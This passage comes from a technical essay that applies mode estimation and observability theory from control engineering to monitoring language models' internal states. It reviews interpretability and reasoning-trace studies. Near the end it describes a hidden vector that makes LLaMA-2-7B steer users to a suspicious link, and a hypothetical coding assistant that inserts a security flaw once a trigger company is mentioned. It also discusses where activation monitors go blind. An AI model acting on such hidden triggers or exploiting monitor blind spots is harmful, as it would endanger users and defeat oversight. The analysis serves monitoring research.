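The model could also have answered "pie" because the copied activations already contained that answer. The researchers ruled this out by changing Ann's food in the second prompt to cod, which does not appear in the first. If the activations had contained the answer, the model would have answered "cod", but it did not. It answered "cod" only when they copied activations from one layer later, after retrieval.

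With 20 groups of entities, Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, relied on position almost alone at the start and end of the list. In the middle, the positional mechanism accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many others came from nearby positions. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms mattered more there. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found similar patterns in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. They described the logit of the entity in group *i* as a sum:

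logit(*i*) = *w*ₚ · *N*(*i*; *p*, σ²) + *w*ₗ · [*i* = *l*] + *w*ᵣ · [*i* = *r*]

*p*, *l* and *r* are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. *N* is a bell curve that is wider in the middle of the list. Each square bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The weights *w*ₗ and *w*ᵣ also vary with position. The formula's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's answer probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. Predictions from position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating every entity as equally likely.

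The mechanisms also affect one another. When the positional and lexical mechanisms pointed to nearby groups, the lexical signal grew and the positional one shrank. A nearby reflexive signal suppressed the lexical one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that the model uses the mechanisms at the same time. The 0.95 alone doesn't establish this. They fitted the formula to averages over 150 interventions per setting, and a model that used a single mechanism each time could produce the same averages. The suppression is better evidence because it is easier to explain if both mechanisms are running.

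### Differences between models

Different models can learn different algorithms for the same task, which is separate from one model using different algorithms on different inputs. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained models to track a set of objects through up to 100 shuffles, and each model learned one of two algorithms.

The associative algorithm combines neighbouring shuffles into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, so eight shuffles take three rounds. The parity-associative algorithm first works out whether the total number of two-object swaps is odd or even, which rules out half the possible arrangements, and then finds the rest of the answer by combining in a similar way. Models that learned the associative algorithm generally performed better on longer sequences.

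Training runs that differed only in the order of the data could produce different algorithms. Li and colleagues could also push models towards the second algorithm by first training them to predict odd or even. They identified each model's algorithm by copying activations between runs of the model and by using probes, and the two tests agreed.

In the heated room, this is the difference between which heater someone installed and whether it is on. An engineer can identify the heater once, before switching on the monitor, so a mode estimator only needs to estimate what changes while the machine runs.

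### Arithmetic as a collection of rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that language models do arithmetic in a way that falls between recall and calculation, although separate modes for the two seem likely there. In the middle and later layers of Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for correct answers, where a neuron is a single number inside an MLP layer.

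Most of these neurons follow simple rules. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to an even first number or to a particular pattern of digits. No single rule picks out 158, but the neurons' combined contributions do. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems that rule should apply to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. The other rules still produced the right answer most of the time.

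The model used the same collection of rules when it made mistakes. Sums it got wrong did not activate fewer of these neurons than sums it got right, but the neurons' total support for the right answer was slightly weaker. An estimator designed to detect a separate "faulty arithmetic" mode might therefore not find one.

The number of mechanisms researchers find also depends on the size of the parts they examine. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components are similar across examples of a task, but also too similar across unrelated tasks to isolate what is specific to each one. Circuits made of neurons are specific to a task, but the neurons shared across the task's examples make up only a small part of each example's circuit. A model can therefore seem to use one mechanism for everything when researchers study components, and almost one per example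 when they study neurons.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested whether Llama models use different neurons for the same calculation written as a sum, a word problem or Python code. A small set of neurons was important in all three. When a model failed in one format but succeeded in another, the researchers copied these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% in multiplication, while copying random neurons' activations corrected almost none.

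Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come mostly from different activations in a shared circuit. But many of the copied neurons respond to features of the result, so the intervention may simply have supplied the answer. They also did not intervene on attention or the earlier layers, where a model might well handle a word problem differently from a sum.

Outputs that look like separate modes can also come from a continuous quantity. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. In a shorter sum, 123 + 392 + 136, the model needs the carry from 23 + 92 + 36 = 151 to write the hundreds digit. That is 1.51 hundreds, so the carry is 1. The paper found that the activations for carries of 1 and 2 form a continuum, varying smoothly with the value before rounding (here 1.51). It suggests that the model has a noisy estimate of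 this value and in effect rounds it down, which would explain why errors cluster where the value is close to a whole number. If the true value is 1.98, a small error can turn a carry of 1 into a carry of 2.

### Competing strategies

Researchers have studied competition between strategies most precisely in small models trained on artificial data. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) gives a simple formula for it:

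prediction = α(*x*) · *g*(*x*) + (1 − α(*x*)) · *h*(*x*)

The predictor *g* uses what the model memorised in training, the predictor *h* uses examples in the prompt, and the weight α depends on the input *x*. If α is nearly always close to 0 or 1, the model has two modes. If α is often in between, the model often blends the two strategies, and naming only one of them does not fully explain the answer.

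Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, measured such weights in a two-layer network trained on sequences of symbols from a fixed set of random processes. The network could predict the next symbol by finding the most similar processes from training, or by using statistics from the current sequence alone. It could do either by counting single symbols or pairs, giving four possible algorithms. A weighted average of the four algorithms' predictions reproduced the network's probabilities almost exactly. Making the sequence longer could change which algorithm dominated, sometimes abruptly, so the same network can rely almost entirely on one algorithm for some inputs and blend several for others.

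*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) also predicted a network's output well with a weighted average, in this case of a memorising and a generalising strategy. The network's behaviour fell into two clear regions, and a different strategy explained it better in each. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a network that passes through discrete strategies. In both papers, the changes happened as the researchers varied the training, so although they look like changes of mode, they are again mostly differences between models.

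The balance can even shift while a model processes a single token. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) converted the activations at each layer into answer probabilities, as if that layer were the last. On questions such as the capital of Illinois, OLMo-2 13B typically favoured the biggest city (Chicago) in its middle layers and the capital (Springfield) by the end. The smallest GPT-2 favoured the wrong city throughout, while Llama-3.1 405B favoured the right one throughout. The reversal was not clear on logic puzzles. Where it occurs, an estimator's result would depend on which layer it reads.

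### Exploring and exploiting

The clearest case of a model switching back and forth as it writes comes from a simpler task. In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) asked five models with 2 to 9 billion weights to name as many animals as they could. Like people, the models listed several related animals, such as farm animals, then jumped to another category. Leckie and colleagues call staying in a category exploiting and jumping to a new one exploring.

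A classifier used Gemma-2-9B's activations to predict whether the model would jump. Its AUROC was 0.72 using activations from just before each animal and 0.87 using activations at the animal itself. The training data excluded the test categories, so the classifier had not just learned that certain animals tend to follow others.

The researchers then changed the model's activations as it wrote. Adding the direction they had found raised the share of jumps from 0.29 to 0.70, and subtracting it lowered the share to 0.07. One list written with the direction subtracted contained almost only farm animals and repeated cows, pigs and goats. Random changes of the same size had less effect, which is good evidence that the direction influences whether the model jumps. However, subtracting it worked poorly in one of the Llama models.

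Even here, a continuous change preceded the switch. The activations moved further along the direction with each animal the model named in a category. A switch also became more likely as the model ran out of strongly activated animals in that category. This resembles a guard in a hybrid system, where a continuous quantity changes the probability of a switch. However, the two labels came from the text, and a classifier trained on two labels can only return those two. The result also covers only one easy task in small models, so it may not apply to exploring and checking in a reasoning trace.

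### What a single label would get wrong

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports no consensus on whether models reason abstractly or rely on memorisation and heuristics, and describes a mixture as most likely. This matters for mode estimation because giving a single label to a model that uses a mixture can lead to the wrong prediction.

Suppose a model saw some false sums more often in training than the correct versions. On these sums, recall determines 60% of its answer probabilities and calculation determines the other 40%.

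| Answer | Recall alone | Calculation alone | 60/40 blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised false total | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Correct total | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

The model is about twice as likely to give the correct total as the false one. But a single label would be "recall", because recall has the larger weight, and anyone using that label would expect the false total.

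More evidence can make the error worse. Suppose a mode estimator lists only "recall" and "calculation", starts with even odds, and updates on each answer the model gives to these sums. The false total is 50 times as likely under recall as under calculation, while the correct total is only 2.35 times as likely under calculation as under recall. If the two totals appear in the proportions the blend produces, the odds in favour of recall roughly double with each answer. After ten answers, the estimator would typically assign recall a probability of over 99.9%, although recall's weight never rose above 60%.

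An estimate of "60% recall" is also ambiguous, because the model could blend the two strategies on every sum, or use only recall on 60% of sums and only calculation on the rest. Both produce the last column of the table on average. If someone could cleanly switch off recall, they could tell which is happening. The probabilities would change on every sum if the model blends the strategies, but on only 60% of sums if it uses one at a time.

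Adding "blend" to the list of modes would help only if the weights stayed near 60/40. If the weights vary with the input, as they did in Park and colleagues' network, the estimator should track them as continuous values and use a single label only when one strategy has nearly all the weight.

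## When two modes can be told apart

Some ambiguities remain no matter how much data an estimator collects or how good its statistics are. For example, blending two modes can produce the same average answers as switching between them. More work on the estimator won't resolve such ambiguities, so engineers look for them before they build it.

Two modes are distinguishable if they cannot produce the same measurements from the starting states of interest. A system is observable if its measurements determine both its mode and its continuous state. It is diagnosable if any fault can be detected from the measurements within a fixed number of steps after it begins.

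### Two rules for one number

Suppose a machine's state is a single number *x*, which a sensor reads directly. Mode A changes *x* to 0.9*x* at each step, and mode B changes it to 0.5*x* + 0.4. One step is usually enough to tell them apart. From 2, for example, A gives 1.8 and B gives 1.4. The exception is a start at 1:

| Step | Mode A | Mode B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
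| 2 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.825 | 0.096 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.813 | 0.156 |

The second step separates the modes unless the sensor is too noisy to detect the gap. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.02 in either direction, a reading of 0.83 fits both modes. By step 4 the gap is nearly four times as large, so the same sensor could tell them apart. If the errors follow a bell curve, no reading completely rules out either mode, and engineers have to decide how long to wait for stronger evidence.

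Waiting helps only if the machine stays in one mode. A noise-free reading of 0.85 at step 2 shows that the machine was in B for the second step, but it could have been in A for the first. Kajdan, Aubry and Kratz, in *Observability of affine discrete-time asynchronous switched systems*, note that one early analysis assumed for this reason that the system stays in each mode for a minimum time. The states that Harrasse and colleagues found in reasoning models lasted about four to six sentences, so a monitor that takes one reading per sentence gets only a few readings per state.

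If mode B instead changes *x* to 0.5*x*, with no constant, the modes can be told apart after one step from any starting point except 0. From 0, *x* stays at 0 forever in both modes, so even a perfect sensor gives identical readings. Babaali and Pappas (2005) point out in *Observability of Switched Linear Systems in Continuous Time* that every linear system without inputs has this problem, because a state of zero produces a reading of zero in every mode.

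Other coincidences last only a moment. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Adaptive Stabilizability* (2026) gives an example that amounts to a cart whose motor may be wired backwards. The controller sets the motor's force in proportion to the cart's distance from a mark. As the cart rolls past the mark, the force is zero, so at that instant the cart moves the same way in both modes. Once it is past the mark, the motor pushes in opposite directions in the two modes.

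### The rank condition

Most sensors measure only part of a machine's state. Suppose the state *x* is a list of *n* numbers. In mode *i*, each step multiplies it by a matrix *A*ᵢ, and the sensor reads *C*ᵢ*x*. The readings are then *C*ᵢ*x*, *C*ᵢ*A*ᵢ*x*, *C*ᵢ*A*ᵢ²*x* and so on. Stacking the matrices for the first 2*n* readings gives:

*O*ᵢ = [*C*ᵢ ; *C*ᵢ*A*ᵢ ; … ; *C*ᵢ*A*ᵢ²ⁿ⁻¹]

Babaali and Pappas discuss a test known as the rank-2*n* condition. For modes 1 and 2, it requires:

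rank [*O*₁ *O*₂] = 2*n*

The rank of a matrix is the number of columns left after discarding any that are sums of multiples of the others. This matrix has 2*n* columns, so the condition requires all of them to be independent. If a starting state *x*₁ in mode 1 gave the same readings as a starting state *x*₂ in mode 2, then *O*₁*x*₁ − *O*₂*x*₂ would be zero, which is possible with independent columns only if both states are zero. The condition also excludes any non-zero state whose readings are all zero.

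Babaali and Pappas work in continuous time, where the derivatives of the reading at one instant take the place of successive readings. The algebra is the same if the machine stays in one mode while the sensor takes the readings. For the rules 0.9*x* and 0.5*x*, *n* is 1 and the matrix is:

| | Mode A | Mode B |
|---|---|---|
| First reading | 1 | 1 |
| Second reading | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Its determinant is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. This is not zero, so the rank is 2 and the two modes can be told apart whenever the starting point is not 0.

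The constant in 0.5*x* + 0.4 needs a different test. Kajdan and colleagues add a column for the difference between the two modes' constant terms. If this column raises the rank, no choice of starting states can cancel that difference, and the modes can be told apart from every starting state. For three readings, the columns are (1, 0.9, 0.81) for A, (1, 0.5, 0.25) for B and (0, 0.4, 0.6) for the constant. The first two have rank 2 and all three have rank 3, so three readings always separate the modes, even from 0. With two readings, the rank can't exceed 2, so the test fails. This result is correct because a machine that starts at 1 gives the same two readings in both modes.

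The rank-2*n* condition is often stricter than necessary. Babaali and Pappas show that mode 1 can be distinguished from mode 2 for almost every starting state if rank [*O*₁ *O*₂] is greater than rank *O*₂. In one of their examples, the state consists of two numbers and the sensor reads only the first. The combined rank is 3 instead of 4, and the modes are ambiguous only when the second number is zero, because the first number then grows at the same rate in both modes. The readings still determine the state exactly in that case, but not the mode.

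These tests are for linear modes, and a language model is highly nonlinear. *A Mode-wise Adaptive Observer for Autonomous Switched Nonlinear Systems* (2026) notes that passing the corresponding rank test for a nonlinear system is sufficient but not necessary for recovering its state. A language model that failed such a test might therefore still be observable.

### Mode signatures

Engineers often compare modes using consistency checks like those in HyDiag. For the original modes A and B, the first check is whether the new reading equals 0.9 times the old one, and the second is whether it equals 0.5 times the old one plus 0.4. The pattern of passes and failures is the mode's signature. Mode A normally passes the first check and fails the second, while mode B does the reverse. From *x* = 1, both modes pass both checks, so the checks can't tell them apart.

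Some modes always have the same signature as each other. Hofbaur, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues, in *Overcoming Non-Discernibility through Mode-Sequence Analytic Redundancy Relations in Hybrid Diagnosis and Estimation*, call these non-discernible modes. In their example, two modes have different internal equations but the same relationship between input and output, so while the machine stays in either mode, its inputs and outputs fit both.

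A switch between the two modes is still visible because the continuous state carries over and the new mode's equations convert it into a different output. Hofbaur and colleagues wrote checks for sequences of modes, such as "mode 1 twice, then mode 2". In a simulation, these checks identified the switches and their direction, which also gave the mode after each switch. But the number of checks grows quickly with the number of modes. With three readings, two modes give 8 sequences and ten modes would give 1,000. The mode of a machine that never switches also remains ambiguous unless someone forces it to switch.

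Noise can sometimes help distinguish two modes. *Observability Criteria and Estimator Design for Stochastic Linear Hybrid Systems*, by Hwang, Balakrishnan and Tomlin, considers a constant quantity and a sensor with two possible gains. A reading of 6 could mean a quantity of 3 at a gain of 2, or a quantity of 2 at a gain of 3. If the sensor's errors are larger in one mode, engineers who know both noise levels and have enough readings to estimate their spread can use it to tell which gain is in use. In a language model, the size of a simplified rule's prediction errors might likewise help identify the mode.

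### Inputs that force a difference

An engineer who can act on the machine can also choose inputs that help reveal its mode. Suppose the next value of *x* is 0.9*x* + *u* in one mode and 0.5*x* + *u* in the other, and the engineer chooses *u* at each step. If *x* starts at 0, setting *u* to 1 for one step takes *x* to 1 in both modes. If the engineer then sets *u* back to 0, the next reading is 0.9 in the first mode and 0.5 in the second.

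De Santis, Di Benedetto and Pola (2008), in *Observability and Detectability of Linear Switching Systems*, give an exact condition for when such an input exists. If the input enters mode *i* through a matrix *B*ᵢ, modes *i* and *h* must satisfy:

*C*ᵢ*A*ᵢᵏ*B*ᵢ ≠ *C*ₕ*A*ₕᵏ*B*ₕ for some *k* smaller than *n*ᵢ + *n*ₕ

Here *n*ᵢ and *n*ₕ are the numbers of continuous quantities in the two modes. In a machine that moves in steps, each side is the reading *k* + 1 steps after a machine at rest receives a single pulse of input. In the example, the two sides are both 1 for *k* = 0, but 0.9 and 0.5 for *k* = 1. If the pulse responses differ anywhere, some input separates the modes whatever the starting state, and almost any input works.

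Babaali and Pappas give an example where a poorly chosen input fails to separate two modes. In one mode *x* changes at a rate of *x* + *u*, and in the other at 2(*x* + *u*). If *x* starts at 1 and the engineer holds *u* at −1, *x* stays at 1 in both modes. An input that increases steadily would separate them. This pair meets the condition of De Santis and colleagues but not the stricter definition in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Distinguishability of Linear Control Systems* (Lou, 2011). That definition requires the outputs to differ for every input and every pair of starting states, unless the input and both starting states are all zero.

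### Recognising a fault after it happens

A monitor often doesn't need to identify every mode, or identify any of them immediately. De Santis and Di Benedetto (2016), in *Observability and Diagnosability of Finite State Systems*, study machines that move between a finite number of states and output a symbol in each. They mark some states, such as faults, as critical and ask whether an observer who sees only the symbols can always tell that the machine has been in a critical state.

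In one example, the faulty state and two healthy states all output "a", but only the faulty state has a "b" both before and after it. An observer who sees "b, a, b" therefore knows that the machine was in the faulty state one step earlier. The fault is diagnosable with a delay of one step, though it is not observable as it happens. The guarantee does not cover a machine that starts in the faulty state, because no "b" comes before the "a".

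In another example, the machine can produce the same symbols by two routes. Each route includes a fault, but at a different step, so the observer can tell that a fault occurred but not exactly when. Similarly, a monitor for a language model might establish that the model guessed somewhere in a derivation but not at which step.

### What the text determines

*Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a language model is observable from its text. The paper treats the model's state as the window of tokens it can currently read, which drops its oldest token whenever the model adds a new one.

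If both the computation and the choice of token are deterministic, an observer who sees the output can reconstruct everything in the context window once the model has written enough to fill it. An observer who also knows the prompt can do this from the start. The proof follows almost directly from the setup, because the state is the text. The activations are a fixed function of the text, so each text has only one set of activations. Sampling tokens at random does not by itself hide anything from an observer who sees all the text, because the sampled tokens appear in it.

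The result depends on the model feeding only visible tokens back into itself. Liu and colleagues proved that some models would not be observable if they fed back continuous vectors instead. They also tested what happens when the provider adds a system prompt, an instruction that the user can't see.

In the simplest test, the hidden prompt was one of 100 single tokens, and the model always picked its most probable next token. Liu and colleagues used opening text from a dataset of film reviews and compared up to 100 tokens of output. They then tried hidden vectors that do not correspond to any one token, and a hidden memory that the model updated from its own output. The user did not know how many tokens the memory held.

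| What was hidden | Largest group with identical text, GPT-2 | Largest group with identical text, LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 35% | 20% |
| A vector averaging ten tokens | 70% | 15% |
| The size of a one-step memory | 80% | 30% |

In the first row, about 35 of the 100 hidden tokens led GPT-2 to write exactly the same text, although its activations differed. So visible text does not determine the activations when part of the prompt is hidden. The model may still have been in the same mode each time, because a single stray token may have had little effect on how it worked.

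Always picking the most probable token hides small differences in the other tokens' probabilities. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that different inputs almost always lead to different output probabilities, and cites studies that often recovered a model's input from those probabilities. A user who could see all the probabilities might therefore be able to work out a hidden prompt.

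Liu and colleagues also optimised a user prompt to make GPT-2's next-token probabilities differ as much as possible between 1,000 hidden tokens. The largest group of hidden tokens that produced identical text fell to about 1%, so the text still did not identify every hidden token. The method also allowed prompts made of arbitrary vectors, which an ordinary user could not type.

### What the activations determine

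A developer can see the system prompt and record every activation without sensor noise. Someone who downloads a model's weights and supplies the whole prompt can do the same by running the model on the text.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different texts give different activations for all but a negligible set of possible weights. The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. In billions of comparisons across six models, however, they found no two texts with the same activations. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies how to do this with a gradient-based search, which requires the model's weights.

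The activations therefore contain everything in the text that could determine the mode. The mode may still be hard to find, because activations also differ between texts that the model handles in the same way. A developer has better measurements than a plant engineer, but still needs a way to map activations to mode labels.

Any difference between two modes of a language model must appear somewhere in its complete activations, whereas the temperature of the heated room does not show whether the heater is on. The model has fixed weights and no separate switch, so the activations for all the tokens so far determine the probabilities of every next token. If two situations had identical activations, the model would behave the same way in both, and there would be no difference in mode to detect. But most monitors read only a few layers or tokens, where two modes can coincide, as A and B do at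 *x* = 1, even if they differ elsewhere.

Researchers have mapped activations to states in much simpler networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work from the 1990s on recurrent networks, which read a sentence one item at a time. Giles, Omlin and their colleagues sorted the networks' internal activations into a finite set of states and described the networks' decisions as moves between those states.

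Even complete access to a network may not yield a unique explanation of how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. More than one algorithm also passed tests that compare interventions on the network with interventions on the algorithm. These networks were tiny, and stricter criteria might rule out some of the explanations. But nobody can list all the candidates for a large model, so finding one explanation that fits is weak evidence that it is the only one.

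Two modes can be told apart when they predict different behaviour. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated three retrieval mechanisms by copying in activations from another prompt. This made each mechanism produce a different answer, so the answer indicated which mechanism the model was using.

Ordinary prompts are less reliable for telling modes apart, because the prompt helps determine the mode. An engineer who applies a test input to a pump can usually assume that the pump stays in the same mode during the test. Giving a language model a new sum can show whether it can calculate, but not whether it calculated 36 + 59 a moment ago. Developers can partly get around this by restoring the model's exact state and continuing from it in several ways, which isn't possible with a chemical plant.

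### Modes defined by what happens later

Some modes matter mainly because of the output they lead to. Liu and colleagues optimised a hidden vector so that LLaMA-2-7B, when asked "Are large language models dangerous?", would begin its answer exactly as it did without the vector and then send the user to a suspicious link. They report that creating such a vector took less than ten minutes on consumer graphics cards.

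A user who saw only the text could not detect the fault until the harmful link appeared. A developer could see different activations from the start. But to raise a useful alarm, they would need to know that this difference leads to a bad link, because many other hidden vectors change the activations without doing harm.

In other cases the activations contain no warning yet. Suppose a coding assistant writes sound code until the user mentions a certain company, and then adds a security flaw. Until the company is mentioned, a conversation that will mention it can be identical to one that won't, so no monitor could tell them apart. Similarly, the rules 0.9*x* and 0.5*x* both give zero when *x* is zero, so they differ only after an input makes *x* nonzero. Testers would have to mention the company, or examine the weights to find the rule that adds the flaw.

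Random sampling also limits how well two modes can be told apart. If a model that samples its tokens has a 2% chance of producing a harmful continuation from some point, neither "safe" nor "unsafe" describes its current state well. The activations determine that probability, but not which continuation will occur. A developer could estimate the probability by restoring the state and generating many continuations. With 100 continuations, there is an 87% chance of seeing at least one harmful case. If the probability of harm were 1 in 10,000, that chance would be about 1%.

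## Fitting switching models to reasoning traces

Engineers who check whether two modes can be told apart already have equations for both, but nobody has equations for a language model's modes, so researchers have to learn the equations from recorded traces without mode labels. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, by Carson and Reisizadeh, and the work of Harrasse and colleagues both do this with a switching linear dynamical system, a hybrid system in which each mode has its own linear rule, as in the heated room example.

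### One linear rule per mode

Both studies take one measurement per sentence: the activations at one layer when the model finishes the sentence. That is thousands of numbers, so the researchers compress them to a short list, *x*. If the model is in mode *i*, the next measurement is:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *A*ᵢ*x*ₜ + *b*ᵢ + noise

Here *A*ᵢ is a matrix and *b*ᵢ is a list of constants. The noise follows a bell curve, and its spread also depends on the mode. A transition matrix holds the probabilities of switching modes from one sentence to the next. In the room example, *A* is 0.99 in both modes, and *b* is 0.05 or 0.45.

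*Recurrent Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (Linderman, Blei and colleagues, 2016) describes the general version, in which *x* can be measured only through noisy sensors. Activations have no sensor noise, so the next measurement depends only on the mode and the current measurement. We therefore need to track only one probability per mode, as with the pump.

The two studies compress the activations differently. Carson and Reisizadeh use principal component analysis to keep the 40 directions in which the activations vary most, which hold about half the variance. They compress because fitting rules to the full activations would be impractical. Harrasse and colleagues train a small encoder network with a method called CEBRA. The encoder learns to give neighbouring sentences of a trace similar coordinates, and to separate sentences that are far apart in the trace or come from different problems.

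### Learning the rules and the modes together

The researchers could find the rules by ordinary regression if they knew each sentence's mode, and could work out the modes if they knew the rules. They know neither, so both studies use expectation-maximisation, which starts with a guess and alternates between estimating the modes and estimating the rules.

Suppose someone has a temperature log from the heated room but doesn't know what the heater does. For four different minutes, they subtract 0.99 times the old temperature from the new one and get 0.02, 0.08, 0.42 and 0.48. They guess that one mode adds 0.1 degrees and the other adds 0.3, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. Under that guess, 0.08 has an 8% chance of coming from the second mode, and 0.42 has a 99% chance. They then recompute each mode's constant as an average of all four values, weighting each value by the probability that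 it came from that mode, and repeat both steps with the new constants.

| | First mode adds | Second mode adds |
|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| After one round | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| After two rounds | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The full method also re-estimates the matrices, the noise and the transition probabilities in each round. No round lowers the probability of the data under the model, but a bad starting guess can lead to a poor final fit.

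### Choosing the number of modes

The example assumed two modes. More modes can always fit the data at least as well, so researchers need a penalty for adding them. Both studies use the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = −2 log *L* + *p* log *N*

*L* is the probability of the data under the fitted model, *p* is the number of parameters, and *N* is the number of observations. The preferred model is the one with the lowest BIC. With 40 dimensions, each extra mode adds about 2,460 parameters. With 40,000 observations, an extra mode lowers the BIC only if it makes each observation more than about 1.4 times as probable on average.

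BIC works well when the data come from a model of the assumed kind, and badly otherwise. Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, simulated animals with exactly two behaviours and violated one model assumption at a time, generating 100 datasets of 5,000 observations for each case.

| Simulated data | BIC chose two modes |
|---|---|
| Exactly as the model assumes | 100% |
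| Some animals move faster than others | 79% |
| 0.5% of measurements are outliers | 30% |
| Measurements within a mode drift over time | 5% |
| Time spent in a mode follows the wrong distribution | 0% |

When BIC was wrong, it usually chose three modes, and the extra mode accounted for whatever the equations had left out. Reasoning traces probably break several of these assumptions at once, since problems differ and a linear rule is a crude description of a language model. The number of modes BIC chooses is therefore weak evidence of how many the model really has.

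Carson and Reisizadeh arrived at four modes even less directly. They fitted a single linear rule to all their traces, clustered its prediction errors, and used BIC and a similar criterion to choose the number of clusters. The clustering ignores the order of the sentences.

### How well four modes predict the next sentence

Carson and Reisizadeh collected about 9,800 traces from eight openly available models on question-answering and reasoning tasks. After removing very small moves from one sentence to the next, they had about 40,000 moves left. That is only about four per trace, so most traces offered little chance to see a mode persist.

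They scored each model by *R*², the share of variance in the next measurement that the model predicted. They also removed parts of the model to find out which mattered.

| Model | *R*² on held-out traces |
|---|---|
| Four modes, 40 dimensions | 0.74 |
| Four modes, all dimensions | 0.60 |
| One mode, 40 dimensions | 0.58 |
| One linear rule for the full activations | 0.51 |
| Four modes that each add only a constant | 0.35 |

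Going from one mode to four raised *R*² by 0.16. Letting the next measurement depend on the current one within each mode raised it by 0.39, so most of the predictive power comes from smooth change rather than switching. The paper's text also gives its main result, the full model's held-out *R*², as 0.68 instead of 0.74, so the benefit of switching is less certain than the table suggests.

The learned rules carried over better between tasks than between models. Rules learned from Llama-2-70B on school mathematics scored 0.73 on the same task and 0.65 on another kind of question. They scored 0.48 on Mistral-7B's traces for mathematics and 0.37 on its traces for the other questions. Anyone monitoring a new model family would probably have to refit the rules.

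Carson and Reisizadeh suggest that the four modes might correspond to breaking a problem down, assembling an answer, exploring, and getting stuck in a failing loop, but they report no test of this interpretation.

### Predicting acceptance of misinformation

A second experiment by Carson and Reisizadeh comes closer to detecting an unsafe mode. They had Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B-IT reason for about 50 steps on topics such as vaccination and conspiracy theories. In some traces, they inserted prompts that pushed the model towards a false claim. At each step, they asked a true-or-false question about the claim. The model's belief score was the probability it gave to "true", divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false".

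The scores clustered near 0 and 1, and the researchers fitted three modes: factual, uncertain and accepting the misinformation. The fitted model predicted whether the final score would exceed 0.5 with 0.88 accuracy for Llama and 0.85 for Gemma.

These figures are hard to interpret because the paper does not state how much of each trace the model was given before it predicted the final belief. An accurate prediction would be impressive from step 5 but not from step 49. The inserted prompts also made the cause visible in the text, so a monitor could have looked for them instead.

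The baselines, too, are uncertain. They were a single linear rule and a GRU, a small recurrent neural network:

| Result | In the text | In the table |
|---|---|---|
| *R*² of the linear rule | about 0.45 | 0.35 and 0.33 |
| *R*² of the recurrent network | 0.57–0.58 | 0.48 and 0.46 |
| Baselines' accuracy on final belief | 0.62–0.78 | 0.52–0.68 |

The three-mode model beats the baselines on either set of numbers, but its lead in accuracy over the best one could be about 10 points or about 20. The researchers withheld the fitted parameters to prevent misuse, which makes the discrepancy harder for others to resolve.

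### Base models and reasoning models

Harrasse and colleagues used fitted modes to study how training a model to reason affects it. They compared four base models with versions tuned for reasoning, using three sets of mathematics problems and one set of general knowledge questions. In the table, the effective number of modes counts each rarely used mode as less than one. The last column is the average distance between the transition probabilities and a uniform distribution over next modes.

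| Model pair (base → reasoning) | Effective number of modes | Probability of staying | Distance from random switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 |

The last column adds almost no information to the other two, although Harrasse and colleagues treat it as their most consistent evidence because it rises in all four pairs. If a model with *K* modes stays in its mode with probability *p*, and switches to each other mode with probability at most 1/*K*, the distance is exactly *p* − 1/*K*. Putting the table's averages into this formula reproduces all eight distances to within 0.02. For Qwen-14B, the distance rises only because the reasoning model uses more modes, and BIC estimates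 the number of modes poorly.

Their control experiments provide better evidence because they fix the number of modes at five. In all three model pairs, the reasoning model stayed in its current mode more often than the base model on all four datasets. This was still true when the researchers trained the encoder on random pairs of sentences instead of neighbouring ones, so the encoder's bias towards continuity does not explain the difference. Correctness does not explain it either, since on problems that both versions of Qwen-14B solved, a mode lasted 8.65 sentences on average in the reasoning model and 2.86 in the base model.

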